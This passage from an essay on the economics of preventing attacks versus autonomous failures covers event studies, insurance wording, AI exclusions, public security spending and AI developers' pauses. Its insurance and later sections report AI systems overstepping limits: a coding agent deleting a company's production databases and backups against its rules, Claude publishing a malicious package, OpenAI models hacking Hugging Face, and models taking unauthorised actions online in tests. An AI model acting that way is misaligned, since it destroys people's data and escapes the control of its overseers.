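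A maker that blames an attacker for a failure may be asked why the attacker got in, and in Europe it would have to report the exploited flaw to the authorities. If it lied about the cause, it could face fraud charges, as Toyota did over its pedals. Makers are probably most tempted to blame an attacker when they hold the only logs and nobody can tell what happened.

### What a breach costs a company

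Lost business can make up for some of the missing liability. Suppose the maker loses business worth 40% of the harm from either kind of failure. Damages and lost business together would then rise to 130% of the harm for autonomous failures and 70% for attacks. The maker would spend $3.7 million on preventing autonomous failures and $2.5 million on guarding against attacks, so the gap in spending would shrink from $2.2 million to $1.2 million. The gap would close only if attacks drove away much more business than autonomous failures did.

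Researchers estimate these losses with event studies, which compare how a company's share price moved around some news with how they would otherwise have expected it to move. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that the average company lost 1.1% of its market value after attackers obtained customers' personal data. Companies also cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened risk management. Attacks that did not expose consumers' financial information seemed to have little effect. In a later version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the attack, which suggests investors also expected damage to the company's reputation or future business.

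Landmann's *The Impact of Data Security on Firm Value* reports a similar average loss of 1.33% over three days for 366 companies that suffered data breaches between 2013 and 2018. But the evidence is less solid than these results suggest. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined news of incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average fall of 0.89%. Incidents can make share prices more volatile and affect similar companies together, and standard tests that ignore this overstate how certain the result is. After the researchers corrected for both effects, chance could explain the overall fall.

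Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents in the health sector cost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no good evidence that ransomware attacks affected share prices. A maker of hospital robots might therefore fear an attack that exposed patients' records more than one that only stopped the robots.

*The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that between 2005 and 2017, a company's shares typically fell before it announced a breach and rose afterwards, often by more than they had fallen. The researchers thought people with inside information might have done some of the earlier selling. A study that measured share prices only in the days after an announcement could miss the loss.

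Most of this research compares how attacked companies did with how they would have done without an attack, so it cannot show whether an internal error would have cost them more. *An Event Study Analysis of the Economic Impact of IT Operational Risk*, by Goldstein, Chernobai and Benaroch (2011), comes closer by comparing types of technology failure at US financial companies over 25 years. They found that failures of a system's functions cost shareholders substantially more than failures involving data. The study doesn't compare errors with attacks directly, because a hacker can shut down a system and an employee can lose data by mistake. But earlier research had concentrated on hacking and malware, and may have given companies too little reason to worry about systems that simply stop working.

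However, data breaches cost companies more in total when criminals cause them. IBM's 2019 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* estimated the average cost at $4.45 million for breaches caused by criminals, $3.50 million for those caused by human error and $3.24 million for those caused by system glitches. According to *Building Crisis Capacity*, which draws on the same report, the average breach cost $1.42 million in lost business and was associated with customer turnover of 3.9%. Attacks may cost more because criminals look for valuable data and try to avoid detection, so the higher cost does not prove that customers judged attacked companies more harshly.

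Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that an attack costs a company less overall. They are weaker evidence about software makers, because most companies in these studies held customers' data and had not written the software that failed. A company that buys insecure software may lose customers while its supplier does not.

The harm to customers can also be much larger than the cost to the company. Maréchal and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 12,000 incidents in which the average cost to the company was $6 million but the median was $170,000, about as much as a typical company spends on computer security in a year. A company facing the median cost may be right, from its own point of view, to spend modestly, but that cost doesn't include what its customers lose if thieves use the stolen data to defraud them.

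### Sympathy for a company under attack

Companies may lose less business after an attack if people see them as victims. The communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs, who developed situational crisis communication theory, found with Sherry Holladay in 2002 that people hold an organisation least responsible for crises in which it also appears to be a victim, such as a natural disaster or an outsider's tampering with its products. People hold it somewhat more responsible for technical accidents and most responsible for human error or misconduct.

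Coombs's theory predicts that a hacked robot maker will usually get less blame than one whose robot had an unavoidable technical fault. But in the hospital example, the maker skipped a cheap check in both cases. Once people learned this, they might treat both injuries as preventable. Coombs also argued that a history of similar crises makes an organisation seem more responsible, even when it is a victim. A maker should therefore get less sympathy the second time it is hacked.

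Business advice on data breaches follows the same reasoning. Walton College's *Maintaining Trust During a Data Breach* suggests that customers and investors may be more understanding of an external breach, especially if the company apologises, explains what happened and acts quickly. An internal breach often points to weak controls or poor training. This is a plausible expectation rather than a measurement of how many customers leave. Vollebregt compared an outside attack with deliberate and accidental internal breaches in an experiment, and found that anger, sympathy and privacy concerns were connected to people's views of the organisation.

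Sympathy can distort companies' spending if winning it costs less than improving security. In Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' car experiments, a poor response to a cyberattack raised blame more clearly than poor preparation did. A carmaker might therefore hire better spokespeople before hiring more security engineers. Customers could correct this only if they learned and understood how well each carmaker had prepared.

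### What insurers cover

Insurance can weaken a maker's incentive further. If an insurer pays for every attack and charges careful and careless makers the same premium, a maker gains nothing by being careful. But an insurer can make the maker spend more on security by inspecting it and setting the premium accordingly. Allen argues that because Congress passed only narrow laws on cybersecurity, insurers' demands largely determined what companies did about it.

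Many cyber policies treat attacks and other failures separately. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* defines a "security breach" as a failure of computer security to prevent events such as unauthorised access or infection by malicious code. A "system failure" is an unintentional and unplanned interruption that does not result from a security breach. The policy covers lost income after either one, but covers data recovery costs only after a security breach. A company might therefore have to pay to restore records wiped by its own faulty program, but not records lost to hackers.

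The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that some policies cover only malicious acts, which would exclude the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Insurers have narrowed the difference in one respect by largely dropping the lower limits they commonly set between 2020 and 2022 for losses caused by a supplier's system failure, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Need for 'Systems Failure' Coverage*.

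AI agents make the distinction harder to draw. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The latest surviving copy was three months old. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, argues that cyber policies are written for intrusions, so they may not cover an agent that destroys records using valid credentials. Coverage depends on the policy's wording. Beazley's definition of unauthorised access includes using a computer system "in an unauthorized manner", and the PocketOS agent had broken its safety rules. A company could argue that breaking those rules met the definition, though its insurer might reply that the company had given the agent its access.

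Claude's malicious package raises the same problem for an AI developer. During one of the tests that reached real systems, the model published three versions of the package in a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believed all 15 belonged to security companies examining the package. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, connects the incident to a question the insurance expert Erin Kenneally asked a year earlier: whether a company's network security policy would cover lawsuits over intrusions by its own agents. Beazley's definition of a security breach includes sending malicious code from a company's computers, so a policy with that wording might apply even without a human attacker.

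### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other claims, such as defamation, from a company's general liability cover. The second excludes only those other claims, and the third excludes injury and property damage from cover for finished products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for directors' liability and professional liability policies.

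These exclusions do not depend on whether someone attacked the AI system, but they could still affect the two hospital cases differently. Suppose the robot uses generative AI to interpret its camera images, and the maker's policy excludes injuries arising from that technology. The insurer could refuse to pay for the injury caused when the robot misread the corridor. If the intruder took control through an ordinary login flaw, that exclusion might not apply, although the policy could have another exclusion for cyberattacks.

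Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Salangsang reports that leading ones now promise to treat a security failure caused by AI like any other, and to cover some deepfake frauds. They often cap the payout, so a $5 million programme might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. A company may therefore find it easier to insure against criminals who use AI than against its own AI agent's mistakes.

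In the model, an exclusion gives a maker more reason to prevent a loss, because the maker cannot pass that loss to an insurer. This works only if the maker can pay. A small company that would go bankrupt after a $5 million claim has little more reason to prevent a $50 million claim than a $5 million one, and the people it injures could go uncompensated after either.

It is unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance and could gain from them, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In July 2026, an executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, still did not know how many had adopted them. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions that year and that state regulators approved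 over 80% of requests. Approval does not oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

Verisk confirmed on 10 July that ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. That was 11 days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, so publicity over the breach cannot explain the decision. Insurers were already worried that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. They would have that problem whether a programming error or a hacker caused the fault.

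The largest AI developers can also limit what they pay by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer that pays $1 million a year loses $10 million, OpenAI covers at most 10% of the loss, which is below the level at which a maker in the model would spend anything. The cap applies equally to attacks and autonomous failures. It does not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when the models broke in. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for the wider community's defences, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed.

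### When attacks attract more money

Manufacturers sometimes spend heavily to prevent attacks even though no court has made them pay. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost more than $100 million, and Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% to 8%. Within weeks, the company announced packaging with three seals, and the Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter medicines. Tylenol recovered most of its market share within about a year.

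The company had strong commercial reasons to act, because customers would not buy a painkiller that they thought might kill them. It acted again after Diane Elsroth's death in 1986, when it stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules. Fear of damages may have contributed in both cases, and the company settled with families of the 1982 victims in 1991. But liability cannot fully explain the decision to give up capsules, because the company won the lawsuit over Elsroth's death in 1988 by proving that it had no duty to stop selling them.

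The federal packaging rule also required extra seals from every manufacturer, so none could gain a cost advantage by leaving them off. A manufacturer that pays for seals on its own has higher costs than its competitors, and it may still lose nervous customers if another brand is poisoned.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability, which reduced their share of the loss, but total spending on aviation security rose sharply. That November, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which took over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors. Taxpayers and passengers covered most of the cost, passengers through a new fee on each flight. Regulators also required stronger cockpit doors.

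Public spending of this kind can replace the maker's own. If the government spent $2 million on equally effective precautions, the expected loss from attacks would fall to $3.7 million before the maker did anything. A maker with a 30% share would then cancel the $0.8 million it had planned to spend. The public would be safer, but total spending on precautions would rise by only $1.2 million.

An autonomous failure can also lead to very expensive precautions. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion. Boeing had to pay to correct its own aircraft, whereas the public paid for much of the work of stopping hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks also killed more than eight times as many people as the two crashes.

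Governments have helped insurers cover losses from both attacks and accidents. Allen describes how Britain set up its terrorism insurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombs in London, and how Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism losses in 2002. Congress had done something comparable for nuclear accidents in 1957, before any attack on an American reactor. In all three cases, insurers wanted help because a single event, whether deliberate or not, could cost more than they could bear. Allen proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses for the same reason. If it covered both kinds of failure, it would not reward makers for calling an accident an attack.

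### How much people value preventing terrorism

Public spending may reflect a real preference for preventing deaths from attacks. The economist Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to compare pairs of policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic accidents. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster, and about as much as preventing a traffic death.

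The comparison with disasters suggests that people consider a death more important to prevent when an attacker causes it. But car crashes are a closer match for autonomous failures than floods are, because they often involve human error or a faulty machine. Viscusi found no clear premium for preventing terrorism deaths over traffic deaths. However, the respondents faced a greater personal risk from traffic, so self-interest may have raised the value they placed on road safety and hidden some extra concern about terrorism.

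Other researchers have suggested a premium large enough to change policy. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, put the usual value of preventing one statistical death at about $6.5 million and thought it might double for terrorism, because people find such risks more frightening and harder to control. A regulator using both figures would approve a $10 million measure expected to prevent one death from terrorism but reject a measure with the same cost expected to prevent one death from a workplace accident.

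Actual spending may exceed the higher value. Econlib (2007) published Viscusi's estimate that domestic terrorism would kill an average of 50 Americans in the following year, with zero deaths the most likely outcome, and inferred that the country was spending over $1 billion for each life saved. This inference is weak because it divides the spending by the deaths that might still happen instead of the deaths that security prevents. If $50 billion of spending prevented 5,000 deaths, the cost would be $10 million per death prevented. Nobody knows how many deaths security prevents, so overspending on preventing attacks is hard to detect.

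### AI institutes and company pauses

Britain and the United States gave security more prominence when they renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks, weapons development and crime. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose priorities included cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

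The institutes' new names are weak evidence of where the money went. "Security" can include the danger of a model that attacks computers by itself, and the British institute continued to study that danger. Allen reports that in August 2026 the institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. A proper comparison would require figures for how much each institute spent on studying attackers and on studying loss of control, before and after its name changed.

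No leading AI developer publishes a safety budget divided between attacks and autonomous failures either, so outsiders cannot test the spending model directly. Many safeguards would be hard to classify anyway because they protect against both. For example, a sealed training system makes it harder for an AI model to escape and for a thief to break in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires evidence-based safety arguments and reviews before it moves a model from research to staff use and then to public release. Most of these measures address autonomous failures, although the reviews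 could also reveal how criminals might use a model.

Anthropic has also delayed products to guard against attackers. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. A company that cared only about legal damages would probably not hold back products to prevent misuse that courts might blame on the user.

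The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it improves safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix a serious weakness, but a company that only waited during those six weeks would gain almost nothing.

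### Separating liability from publicity and fear

No court had ordered either company to pause. OpenAI acted while under pressure from the Senate, so it could have been responding to bad publicity, the prospect of lawsuits or the danger itself. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. Both companies also sell to businesses that might avoid a supplier whose models break into other people's computers. These motives would lead to similar precautions, and the companies' announcements cannot show how much each mattered.

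The law's influence is easier to see when a settlement specifies the precaution. Hyundai and Kia responded to publicity about thefts with a software update, but agreed to fit immobilisers to future cars sold in the United States only after state attorneys general pursued them.

Europe may soon provide a better test, because the new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, a year before the Cyber Resilience Act's main security duties do. In between, researchers could compare how quickly makers fix security flaws in products sold in Europe and in similar products sold only elsewhere. If liability matters as much as the model implies, the European products should improve more, even without a frightening attack. The effect may be hard to find where a country adopts the directive late, or where a maker sends the same update to customers worldwide.
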